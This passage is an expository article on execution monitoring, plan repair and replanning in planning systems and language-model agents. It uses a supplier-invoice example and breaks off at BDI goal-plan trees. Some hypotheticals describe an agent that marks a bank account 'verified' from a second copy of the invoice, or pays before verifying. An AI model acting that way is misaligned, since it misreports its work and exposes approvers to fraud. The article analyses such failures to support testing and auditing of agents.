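# Predicting agents that change their plans: what research on plan repair and execution monitoring implies for testing, monitoring and auditing

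## How an agent carries out a plan and what a surprise does to it

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for actions that lead from the current state of the world to the goal. Researchers who put such programs on robots around 1970 soon found that problems also arise after the plan is made. A door turns out to be shut, or a box is not where the robot's map shows it. The system then needs a way to notice that the plan no longer fits, which planning researchers call execution monitoring, and a way to change the plan or make another.

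Agents that run on large language models have brought these questions back. Such an agent takes a task from a person and calls software tools, one after another, until it finishes or gives up. When something blocks it, it may find another way to do the task that nobody wrote down beforehand. This ability is a large part of why people use such an agent, but it also makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict.

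### States, actions and causal links

Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, give the standard definitions. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Write pre⁺ for the facts an action requires, pre⁻ for the facts it rules out, and eff⁺ and eff⁻ for the facts it adds and removes. The agent can take the action in state s if pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅, and the state afterwards is

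s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

A plan is a set of actions, usually in a fixed order, that a system chooses before execution in order to reach a goal. A sequence of actions is executable when each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce.

Take an agent that pays supplier invoices in six steps.

| Step | What must be true first | What the step makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | invoice received | details known |
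| 2. Match it to an order | details known | invoice matched |
| 3. Verify the bank details in the supplier register | details known, register available | account verified |
| 4. Get approval | invoice matched | payment approved |
| 5. Pay | details known, account verified, payment approved | supplier paid |
| 6. Record | supplier paid | payment recorded |

Step 5 needs a verified account, and only step 3 supplies one. Planning researchers call this a causal link: a later action relies on a fact that an earlier action made true. The link from verification to payment is the most important to monitor, because a convincing invoice with a fraudster's account number can pass every other step. No causal link runs from step 3 to step 4, so according to the table the agent could collect the approval before verifying the account. But if the approver assumes that somebody has already verified it, the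 table lacks a precondition for step 4, and any check that relies on the table will miss the problem.

Either a fixed pipeline or an adaptive agent could carry out these steps. A programmer writes a fixed pipeline's steps and branches in advance, and they do not change while it runs. An adaptive agent can choose new actions during a run when its plan no longer fits. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction between "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that call for predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. A workflow may still use a language model inside a step, so its outputs can vary, but it can follow only the branches that somebody wrote.

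Suppose the supplier register stops responding at step 3. This is an ordinary example of a surprise in the technical sense, a difference between the state expected under the plan and the state the agent observes. Georgievski and Aiello list unresponsive services, calls that fail when used and calls that return something unwanted among the hazards of planning over web services. They also point out that planners tend to assume they have complete information before they start.

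An engineer can look up what the fixed pipeline will do next, such as retry three times and then return an error. The adaptive agent has more options. It can wait, or it can look for the bank details in another source, such as last year's payments or the supplier's website. It can patch its plan or make a new one, perhaps moving the invoice to next week's payment run. It can also hand the job to a person; Anthropic's guide describes agents that pause for human feedback when they hit a blocker. Waiting leaves the causal link intact, but using another source may not. For example, an agent that "verifies" the account number against a second copy of the same invoice has filled in the missing fact without checking it.

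### The monitoring loop of the STRIPS robot

PLANEX, a program from the Stanford Research Institute, is an early and unusually explicit answer to what a system should do when a surprise affects its plan. It supervised a robot with a push bar and a television camera as the robot carried out plans made by a second program, STRIPS. Fikes (1971) describes the first version in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, and Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extend it in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. They write that at every step the executor must be able to determine whether the actions so far produced the expected results, which part of the plan has to come next, and whether that part can run in the current state of the world.

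PLANEX handles all three with one method. STRIPS produces the plan along with a proof that each action's preconditions will hold when the action is due, and PLANEX keeps the facts used in those proofs. It uses them to compute, for each point in the plan, a minimal set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed, which Fikes calls a kernel. PLANEX works backwards from the last kernel, which contains the facts the goal requires. Each earlier kernel contains the next action's preconditions, plus any facts in the following kernel that this action does not supply.

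Before every action, PLANEX looks for a kernel whose facts all hold in the robot's current model of the world, starting at the goal and working back. If the goal kernel holds, the task is done. Otherwise, PLANEX takes the action that belongs to the latest kernel that holds, then searches again. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. PLANEX needs no special rules for skipping or repeating actions. It skips an action whose results already exist because a later kernel holds, and it repeats a failed action because that action's kernel is still the latest one that holds.

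In the invoice example, the kernel just before step 4 is {details known, invoice matched, account verified}, and the kernel just before step 3 is {details known, invoice matched, register available}. With the register down, neither holds, and the two earlier kernels also fail because both include an available register. PLANEX would immediately call for a new plan. It would give STRIPS each kernel as a possible target, so any sequence of actions that leads back to the old plan would do. Whether those sequences include "use another source" depends on the action descriptions an engineer wrote. If the register lookup is the only action that has "account verified" as an effect, every plan STRIPS can produce either waits for the register or fails, and anyone can learn this before the run by reading the descriptions.

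Fikes also worked through an anticipated run with three surprises in it. The task is to push three boxes together. The robot's model has box 1 in the wrong place, lacks box 5 altogether, and shows a closed door as open. STRIPS makes a six-step plan:

1. go to box 1;
2. push it to box 2;
3. enter the next room;
4. go to box 3;
5. push it into the first room;
6. push it to box 2.

The robot bumps into box 5 on the way to box 1, adds box 5 to the model and tries again. It arrives where box 1 should be, touches nothing, takes a picture and corrects the model. Box 1 turns out to be next to box 2 already, so PLANEX omits step 2. Then the robot reaches the closed door and no kernel holds. STRIPS makes a five-action plan that goes through a third room. After the robot carries it out, PLANEX returns to step 6 of the original plan. The robot still gets the boxes together, but it takes nine actions,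 counting the failed attempt at the door, instead of the planned six.

PLANEX compared the plan with the robot's model, so it could not detect the closed door until the robot stood in front of it and corrected the model. An invoice agent has the same limitation if it learns that the register is down only by calling it.

Fikes and colleagues considered the alternative of making a whole new plan after each step, but rejected it as "too costly". Replanning would have been slow, because STRIPS took between three and fourteen minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions on the four test problems it could solve without stored plans.

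Later planning systems kept the loop and varied what it checks. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, describes the loop's general form. A monitor receives sensing information and, when it detects an event, sends the planner the changed state, possibly a changed goal, and any constraints that the old plan imposes on the new one. The paper describes 2007 work by Fritz and McIlraith that attaches to each step the conditions under which the plan remains the best one, and makes a completely new plan when one of those conditions fails. This monitor can abandon a workable plan when a better one appears.

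A monitor can check an action's preconditions before it runs, its effects afterwards, or both. The two checks catch different errors. An effect check after step 3 tests whether the register returned a matching account, while a precondition check before step 5 tests whether the agent's state contains "account verified". If the agent records "account verified" whenever the register call returns, even with an empty record, the precondition check passes and the effect check fails.

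### Three kinds of language-model agent

Most language-model agents have no written preconditions or effects. They do have a loop, and it comes in three main kinds.

The first kind of agent chooses one step at a time. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternates between actions, which change or query the environment, and "thoughts", text that has no outside effect but becomes part of what the model reads next. A thought can set up a plan, track progress or handle an exception, as when a cook who has no salt decides to use soy sauce instead. The model may revise its plan at any step or never state one. This can make surprises hard to detect, because there may be no stated expectation to compare the observation with. The model may also fail to recover from a surprise. Yao and colleagues found runs in which it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not break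 out of the loop.

A second kind of agent makes the plan first and then follows it. The web agent in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) writes its plan once, from the task and a screenshot of the opening page, and a second model turns the plan into at most 30 actions. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a search returns nothing, the executing model may continue with the original steps anyway. In the invoice case, the agent could receive the error at step 3 and still proceed to step 4, and eventually to payment, because those steps come next in the plan.

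Their remedy is the third kind, in which the planner revises the rest of the plan after every step. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan can only include "identify the top contributor", but once the page has loaded, the new plan can contain the name. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a re-planner takes control after each step and either continues, writes a new plan or declares the task complete. The strategy that Fikes and colleagues ruled out because it took too much computation is now a standard pattern. One difficulty is keeping the model from changing steps it has already completed. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that it took precise prompt instructions to ensure that replanning altered only future steps.

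Products blur these categories. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The model requests a tool call, the program runs it and appends the output to the prompt, and the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request. One tool, update_plan, lets the model replace its task plan at any time. The tool requires a plan, but an explanation is optional. Bolin describes no step in the loop that compares the next action with the plan, so the plan is better evidence of what the model intended when it wrote it than of what the agent will do.

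*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) also brings back something close to the old effect check. A model writes up to five actions at once and adds a short prediction to each action whose result it can foresee. A second component compares each prediction with what is observed. If they match, execution continues. If they don't, the agent drops the rest of the batch and plans again from the latest observation. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, an agent that chose one action at a time scored 88.8 out of 100. Batches without the check used 57 percent as many tokens as that agent but scored 83.6. Adding the check raised the score to 88.6 and token use to 65 percent of the one-action-at-a-time agent's.

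Zhu and colleagues also tried a trigger that needs less computation, replanning only when the environment reports a failed action. It scored 3.7 points lower than the full check in one ALFWorld comparison and 5.2 points lower on a set of science tasks, presumably because some surprises look like normal output, as the empty record from the register did. They acknowledge that the full check can miss a wrong strategy when observations match every prediction, and that it can detect a mismatch too late, after an irreversible action.

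### Predicting the outcome and predicting the actions

Someone responsible for an adaptive agent has to predict, bound, test and audit its behaviour. Predicting means stating before a run what the agent will do, precisely enough that the run could prove the statement wrong. Bounding means naming a set of behaviours that the agent will stay within, even if no one can say which of them will occur. One such bound is that the agent never pays an unverified account. Testing means putting the agent in chosen conditions, such as an unavailable register, and recording what it does. Auditing means using the trace, the sequence of actions in the run with their successes and failures, to judge afterwards whether the agent did what it should have.

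Each of these can concern the outcome or the actions, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the two separately by running each task five times. For outcomes, they take the share p of runs that succeed and score the task (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36. For actions, they use one score to compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs. A second score compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's.

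Rabanser and colleagues repeatedly ran 15 models on tasks from two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, and found that outcome consistency was low. From run to run, the agents varied much less in which actions they took than in when they took them. Conditions were unchanged between runs, and the researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero wherever they could, so the variation arose without any surprise. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, so the size of the effect may differ with other designs.

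Counting the types of action an agent performs can miss a change in their order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that performs three types of action on some attempts and only refunds the customer on others, a difference that such a count detects. Suppose the invoice agent runs twice. In the first run it follows the table. In the second it pays at step 3 and verifies at step 5, after the register has come back. Both runs contain the same six actions, so the score for action types is a perfect 1. The sequences differ in two places out of six, so the order score is 0.67. Both runs end with the supplier paid and the payment recorded, but in the second the agent sent the money before anyone had checked where it was going.

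People other than the auditor may also depend on the agent's actions. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, note that an agent may have to communicate a changed plan to others who based their own plans on the old one, and explain it to human supervisors. An approver who signed because the plan put verification first has relied on the old plan in this way.

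An agent's actions can also be easier to predict than their outcome. An agent with a strict rule to retry the register for an hour and then pass the invoice to a clerk will take almost the same steps in every outage, but whether the supplier gets paid that day depends on the register and the clerk.

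## Finding out how the agent revises its plan and how much it changes

Predicting what an adaptive agent will do after a surprise starts with its revision rule. The rule covers when the agent repairs its plan, when it replans and when it abandons the goal, and how much each response may change the plan. It can be as simple as "retry the register for an hour, then pass the invoice to a clerk". In a language-model agent, parts of the rule may be in the program code, parts in the prompt, and parts only in tendencies the model learned in training. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior then has to reconstruct the rule from the documentation and past runs.

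For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Surprise | Response | How far the plan may move |
|---|---|---|
| Register down for less than an hour | Repair: wait, then verify | One added action |
| Register down for longer | Replan: move the invoice to next week's payment run | Any unfinished step may change, but verification still comes before payment |
| Register shows a different account number | Abandon: pass the invoice to a clerk | The agent takes no further action |

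A rule this specific can be proved wrong. If the agent responds to a ten-minute outage by looking through last year's payments, the first row needs correcting. The last column needs a unit, and planning researchers have one.

### Counting what changed

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared old plans with their replacements by counting actions. Their plan distance is the number of actions that appear only in the old plan plus the number that appear only in the new one. For an old plan π and a new plan π′,

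D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|.

If the invoice agent waits for the register and then carries on, it adds one action and drops none, so the distance is 1. If it replaces the register lookup with a search of last year's payments, the distance is 2. Talamadupula and colleagues also use a count of only the dropped actions, |π \ π′|. This measure suits people whose own plans depend on the old one and who need to know which steps will no longer happen.

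Like the count of action types, both counts ignore order, so an invoice agent that pays before it verifies, instead of after, has a plan distance of 0. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, criticise the measure for this. They also object that it treats all substitutions alike, so replacing a truck with another truck counts as much as replacing it with a boat. They prefer a compression distance, which compares the size of the two plans when compressed together with their sizes when compressed separately. Plans that share long sequences of actions compress well together, so this measure is sensitive to order.

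A compression program, however, doesn't account for which orderings matter. It would score a swap of payment and verification much like a swap of matching and verification, even though the table of preconditions shows that the second swap is harmless. A better record would include both the plan distance and whether the new plan still obeys a short list of ordering rules.

### Whether keeping the old plan saves work

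Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that repairing a plan is not always easier than making a new one. As Tewari (2026) summarises the result in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reusing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, and conservative modification, which tries to preserve the old plan, can be strictly harder. The planner has to solve the new problem either way. If it must also keep as much of the old plan as possible, it has to make sure that no other solution keeps more of it.

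A worst-case result covers every possible problem, including those in which the old plan is useless. Ordinary surprises often spoil only part of a plan. Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and found that it produced new plans more efficiently than replanning did and kept them closer to the old ones.

In DriverLog-Time, a test domain where drivers use trucks to deliver packages, Tewari reports that repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0 percent. Someone who used the old plan to predict those actions would have been right about nine times in ten after a repair and about one time in three after replanning. Replanning kept as little as 15 to 20 percent of an original plan. A planner that starts from scratch doesn't favor the truck it chose before over another that would work just as well.

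Goldman and colleagues point out that Fox and colleagues changed the starting state or the goal before execution began, so no agent was halfway through its plan. This limits how well the results apply to predicting a running agent. Goldman and colleagues extended the LPG method to handle surprises in the middle of a run and tested it alongside their own repair method on more than 700 problems in three domains. With both planners, repair again produced plans closer to the original.

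The time savings were less general. Repair was clearly faster in Openstacks, a manufacturing domain with hard planning problems. In Rovers, where vehicles collect data on a planet's surface, LPG needed between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds whether it repaired or replanned, so there was almost no time to save. When planning is already quick, an agent's designer may have little reason to choose repair other than stability.

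### Similar plans can break promises

Fox and colleagues argue that plan stability has a value of its own, because observers and cooperating agents rely on a plan being predictable. If the invoice agent keeps five of its six steps, the approver has one change to review.

Talamadupula and colleagues accept that people rely on an agent's plans, but dispute that the similarity between the old and new plans is a good measure of whether the agent has let those people down. They distinguish three aims a replanning agent may have: to find a workable plan quickly, to stay close to the old plan, or to keep the old plan's commitments, which are facts that others count on, such as a package reaching a packing station. They gave one planner each of these aims in turn on 48 simulated warehouse problems with 1 to 12 packages. Packages fell off their carriers at random, and forklifts and transports broke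 down.

Each aim produced a different kind of plan. Planning from scratch was orders of magnitude faster. Planning for similarity gave the most similar plans but generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch. The researchers offer two explanations. The few actions the planner could not keep may have been the ones others depended on, and some of the actions it did keep no longer achieved the promised result because the world had changed.

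This could happen with invoices. Suppose the approver signed expecting somebody to check the account against an independent source. If the agent replaces the register lookup with a look at a second copy of the invoice, the plan distance is only 2, but the approver's expectation isn't met. If the agent asks a clerk to telephone the supplier, records the answer and schedules the payment for next week, it changes more steps but still meets the expectation. The study gave every commitment the same weight, which a real deployment wouldn't do because some commitments matter far more than others. But the study's main lesson, that a limit on plan distance can't replace a list of who relies on what, doesn't depend on the weights.

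The speed result is compatible with Fox and colleagues' finding that repair was faster, because the tasks differ. Their method adapts the old plan, whereas Talamadupula and colleagues ran a fresh search each time and added similarity to the old plan as something to optimise. Finding a plan close to the old one can be quick, but finding the closest possible one is the hard problem that Nebel and Koehler warned about.

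*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presented the first approach guaranteed to find the valid plan closest to the original. It translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which each old action left out and each new action added counts as one unit of distance, and the solution with the lowest total is the closest plan. An evaluator can compare an agent's revision with that plan. If the closest workable plan was at distance 2 and the agent's revision was at distance 9, the extra seven units of change need another explanation. This comparison requires a written description of the actions with their preconditions and effects, which most language-model agents lack.

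### Three algorithms, three meanings of repair

A developer's statement that an agent "repairs its plan" is less informative than it seems. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) proved that three repair algorithms for hierarchical plans solve three different problems. Hierarchical planners use a library of methods to split tasks into smaller tasks until only actions remain.

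- Rewrite looks for a complete plan that starts from the original situation and begins with exactly the actions the agent has already taken. It makes no attempt to keep the rest of the old plan.
- SHOPFixer follows causal links to the first task that the surprise has made impossible. It replans the smallest part of the hierarchy around that task and widens the area if this fails.
- IPyHOPPER also starts small and widens, but it finds failures by simulating the remaining actions. It checks whether each action can run and disregards the conditions attached to the methods.

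Suppose a method splits a task into actions a, b and c, and after b the agent finds that c has become impossible. The library has another method for the same task, with actions a′, b′ and c′. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER will restart the task with the other method, so the whole run becomes a, b, a′, b′, c′. Rewrite rejects this run because no method in the library produces that sequence from the original task.

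The difference matters when actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent settles an invoice by paying it and then recording the payment, but the recording fails because the ledger is offline. A second method for the same task is to pay and then record the payment in a backup ledger. An agent that starts the task again using the second method could pay the supplier twice, unless "not yet paid" is a precondition of the payment action.

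Whether an agent revises its plan can also depend on whether it rechecks the conditions on its methods. A company might allow bank transfers only to suppliers on an approved list, and attach this condition to the method rather than to the transfer action. If the supplier comes off the list just before payment, SHOPFixer will reconsider the method, but IPyHOPPER will leave the plan unchanged because every action can still run.

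Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some others. A third algorithm, Rewrite, misses many of the repairs they find but can find some that neither of them can. In one satellite problem, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer calibrated it again. Rewrite correctly reported that no repair existed under its definition. The library's methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so no legitimate plan contained two calibrations in a row.

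The researchers then ran all three on 70 planning problems, 50 times each, with one random disturbance per run and a five-minute limit. On the satellite problems, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, and Rewrite repaired between 60 and 85 percent. On the Rovers problems, Rewrite failed 99 times and IPyHOPPER 97 times, but mostly for different reasons. Rewrite ran out of time in only 2 of its failures and proved the rest impossible under its own definition, while IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 78. An agent built on Rewrite would usually find out within the five minutes that it was stuck, though not always quickly, while an agent built on IPyHOPPER would often keep searching until somebody stopped it. The ranking changed on the Openstacks problems because that domain's library placed fewer restrictions on the order of actions. Rewrite and SHOPFixer repaired every plan there, and IPyHOPPER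 missed a few.

A written revision rule has to specify what the agent treats as fixed, whether it may redo work it has already done, and which conditions it checks again before continuing, because the word "repair" doesn't make any of these clear.

### Seven hundred disrupted trips

The most direct comparison of repair and replanning involving language models comes from travel planning. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took itineraries that a traveller had already accepted and made some of the flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. They removed one of these in 500 cases, of which 375 were solvable and 125 were not, because the traveller insisted on a hotel that no longer had a room. They removed two or three at once in another 200 cases, all solvable.

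Yuan and colleagues tested three methods. In full replanning, a language model extracts the requirements from the traveller's request, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a complete itinerary without using the old one. Hierarchical repair uses IPyHOPPER and no language model. In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the existing itinerary and is allowed only a few attempts. The researchers measured the distance between the old and new plans in "logical slots", such as the flight on a given route or the hotel in a given city, so that changes in wording did not count as changes to the plan.

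| Method and model | Single: solvable trips repaired | Single: impossible trips recognised | Single: edits, share kept | Several at once: trips repaired | Several at once: edits, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6, 65% | 93.0% | 9.1, 57% |
| Full replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68% | 6.6, 65% | 85.5% | 9.1, 57% |
| Full replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6, 65% | 84.0% | 9.0, 57% |
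| Hierarchical repair | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0, 93% | 89.0% | 2.2, 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0, 93% | 67.0% | 2.1, 86% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0, 92% | 75.5% | 2.2, 87% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3% | 48% | 1.0, 92% | 67.0% | 2.2, 86% |

Over 500 single disruptions, replanning with Gemini dealt correctly with 485 and hierarchical repair with 484, so success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. But they would have affected the traveller quite differently. Replanning made about 6.6 edits per disruption and kept 65 percent of the itinerary, while hierarchical repair made one edit and kept roughly 92 percent. One edit is the minimum, since the unavailable item has to be removed.

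The averages in the table cover only successful repairs, so a method could look stable merely because it failed on the hard trips. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues compared these two configurations on the 346 solvable trips that both repaired. The gap remained, at 6.8 edits against 1.0. On 167 trips with several disruptions that both repaired, the figures were 9.1 and 2.2.

The columns on edits are the most useful part of the table for prediction. The choice of model changed the success rate by several points but barely affected how much of the itinerary changed. An observer could therefore have predicted how much of an itinerary would survive from the agent's method alone, but would also have needed to know the model to predict whether the revision would succeed. The 65 percent figure can't be assumed for every replanning agent. The constraint solver here built the new itinerary without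 using the old one, whereas a language model that replans usually has the old plan in its prompt and may copy much of it.

The agents varied in how often they recognised that a trip was impossible. Local editing with Qwen recognised only 60 of the 125 impossible trips, and replanning with DeepSeek recognised 85. These trips all had the same kind of conflict, over a required hotel, so the results are little evidence of how agents handle other reasons for abandoning a goal. Even so, the "abandon" row of a revision rule needs its own test, because a method that repairs plans well can still fail to notice when no repair exists.

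Small changes could also take a lot of computation. When a trip had a single disruption, local editing used about 20,000 tokens to make one edit, while replanning used between 938 and 1,369 tokens. Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but with several disruptions it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases.

Yuan and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to repair or replanning themselves, because the methods also differed in their budgets, their feedback and the alternatives they could consider. The trips with several disruptions had different itineraries from one another, so the table can't show how a second disruption affects a given trip. Every method also received a list of what had become unavailable, so none had to detect the changes.

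### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

No method won everywhere in that study, which raises the question of what an agent ought to do in a given case. Tewari answers it with a mathematical model. The model compares the value of three responses when a surprise has damaged a share d of the remaining plan, which has n steps:

- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·n·δ_R(d)
- replan: V − c_P − σ·n·δ_P
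- abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available. Δ(d) is how much worse a repaired plan is than that best plan. The terms c_R(d) and c_P account for the work of revising. The terms δ_R(d) and δ_P are plan distances per step, and σ is the weight that the deployment gives each unit of distance. W is the value of the alternative, such as handing the invoice to a clerk.

Deeper damage lowers the value of repair but doesn't change the value of replanning, so the two values can cross only once, at a threshold d*. The agent should repair its plan when the damage is shallower than d* and replan when it is deeper. If a fresh plan is worth less than W, the agent should never replan. It should repair light damage and abandon the goal when the damage is heavy. A large enough penalty on distance from the original plan can also make repair better than replanning at every depth.

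To find the depth, Tewari counts the broken step and every later step that depends on it, directly or through others. For one broken step picked at random, the expected size of this footprint is

1 + R(G)/n,

where G is the graph of dependencies and R(G) is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other. In a fully serial plan every step depends on all earlier ones. With six steps there are 15 such pairs, and the expected footprint is 1 + 15/6 = 3.5 steps. Losing step 3 affects steps 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 4 of the 6. If the six steps formed two independent chains of three, the expected footprint would be only 2.

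According to the table of preconditions, approval (step 4) does not depend on verification (step 3), so the invoice plan isn't fully serial even though its steps run in sequence. Its footprint, the set of steps affected when one is lost, averages about 3.2 steps. Losing step 3 affects steps 3, 5 and 6, and also step 4 if the approver relies on verification in a way the table doesn't list.

The depth also depends on when the agent learns of the problem, because Tewari counts only the steps still to come. If the agent in a serial six-step plan learns of the outage before it starts, the depth is 4/6. If it learns on reaching step 3, only four steps are left and all four are in the footprint, so the depth is 1. The same outage can therefore put the depth below the threshold in the first case and above it in the second.

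The footprint is an upper limit on how much of the plan is disrupted. For example, if a second official register can verify the account equally well, the agent replaces only step 3, and payment and recording go ahead unchanged.

### Why cheap replanning leads to constant revision

Tewari works through an example with a plan of 30 steps. In it, a repair costs 6d^1.2, makes the plan worse by 8d^1.5 and moves it by 0.25d per step, while replanning moves it by 0.8 per step. Solving for the threshold with these values gives the following:

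| Cost of replanning | Price per unit of distance | Depth above which replanning is better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The third row shows the most worrying case, in which replanning takes almost no effort and changing the plan carries no penalty. The threshold then falls below 1/30, so losing a single step is enough to make the agent discard its plan. A modest penalty raises the threshold back to about half the plan. Tewari concludes that as language models reduce the effort of planning, agents will revise at nearly every disturbance unless their developers penalize plan distance. Each revision would be right by the agent's own criteria, but the people who approved the old plan would bear the consequences.

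If replanning took no effort, then in Tewari's model the only reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it. That may be too narrow. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that a plan made with incomplete knowledge of the world may need extra simulation before anyone can trust it, and a new plan needs this again even if the agent works alone. A developer who uses Tewari's model should count this checking as part of the effort of replanning.

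Many organisations would require a new signature after any change to the plan. This fixed penalty is the same for repair and replanning, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller change. To encourage smaller changes, the penalty has to grow with the number of changed steps. A language model does not calculate such a penalty by itself, so the developer has to build it into the surrounding program, for instance by having the program refuse any revision that changes more than a set number of steps without approval.

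Tewari acknowledges that the model's central assumptions are choices. The model assumes that repair takes steadily more resources, produces worse plans and causes more disruption as damage deepens. For language models, the resources needed may be nearly constant, since one call uses about the same number of tokens whatever the damage. If light repairs take no resources, an agent will patch small problems even without a penalty for changing its plan. The model also makes that penalty proportional to the distance between the old and new plans, and treats every dependent step as damaged. It compares repair with the best possible fresh plan, which biases it towards replanning.

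Tewari ran extensive numerical checks and found no violation of the results, but these checks test only the algebra, not how any agent behaves. The paper includes no new experiments with deployed agents and fits no parameters to data. Tewari works at an investment firm focused on AI and, according to the paper's disclosure, may personally hold investments affected by the topic.

The published data roughly agree with the model. Fox and colleagues found that the advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem. The model reproduces this when the effort of replanning grows with the size of the whole plan and the effort of repair grows only with the size of the damaged part. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, replanning beat hierarchical repair on trips only when several resources failed at once and the strongest model did the replanning. This also fits, because deep damage and effective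 replanning should favour replanning. But the margin was small (186 trips against 178), and Tewari placed these cases on the model's chart by hand.

### Carrying on, patching and finding out more

An agent can also notice a surprise and do nothing about it. Tewari extends the model to a series of surprises, in which a growing mismatch between plan and world makes the plan less efficient without stopping it. If every revision takes some minimum effort, the best policy is to revise only when the mismatch passes a threshold. Until then, the agent keeps following a plan it would not choose if it were starting now. An invoice agent might reasonably keep using a slow register for days before it reorganises its work around a faster one.

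When an agent continues with its plan after a surprise, a trace of its actions doesn't show whether it missed the surprise or noticed it and judged that revising the plan was not worth the effort. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent observed and why it chose to continue.

The agent's history matters too. Tewari supposes that each repair makes the plan slightly harder to work with, and calls the accumulated burden patch debt. Under this assumption, an agent should repair a few times and then rebuild, provided the debt eventually outweighs the extra effort of replanning. The same surprise could then lead to a small patch at first and an entirely new plan after several repairs. In computed solutions for 59 random sets of parameters, the best policy used both responses in 26 cases, and in all 26 it patched first and then rebuilt. Whether real plans build up such a debt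 is an open question, and a repair that tidies the plan could reduce it. A tester can find out for a particular agent by repeating the same surprise after zero, one, two and more earlier repairs.

An agent may also investigate how bad the damage is before it responds. In Tewari's model, this is worth something only if the answer could change the response. Suppose an error from the register is equally likely to mean a brief outage or a permanent closure. Repair is better than replanning by 4 units of value if the outage is brief, and replanning is better by 10 if the closure is permanent. An agent that can't tell which it faces should replan. An agent that investigates first will switch to repair half the time, gaining 4 units each time, so the investigation is worth up to 2 units. If every such error meant a permanent closure, investigating would be a waste and always replanning would be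 right.

An observer can estimate many of these quantities from an agent's own logs. Failed precondition checks show how many steps an unexpected event made unworkable, token counts and delays show how much computation and time each revision took, and saved copies of the plan from before and after show how far it changed. The loss of quality from repairing is harder to estimate, because a run shows the result of only one response. Tewari suggests occasional paired audits, in which the same agent faces the same disruption twice, once repairing its plan and once replanning.

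## Counting and limiting the behaviours that recovery makes possible

A revision rule covers one surprise at a time. A run can contain several, and each response affects which surprises can follow, so a short rule can allow a very large number of different runs. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated this number for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Programmers give a BDI agent a library of plans, each labelled with the goal it serves and the conditions in which the agent may use it. If a plan fails, the agent picks an untried plan for the same goal, and the goal fails when none remains. Neither the library nor this rule changes during a run, so it is possible to count every trace the agent could produce.

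### The goal-plan tree

Winikoff and Cranefield arrange the library as a tree. A goal is achieved if any one of the plans below it succeeds, and a plan succeeds only if all the subgoals below it are achieved. In the regular trees they analyse, there are d layers of goals, every goal has j plans, and every plan has k subgoals, except that plans at the bottom have none. Plans also contain actions. In their main examples, a bottom plan is a single action, and every other plan has one action before its first subgoal and one after each subgoal.

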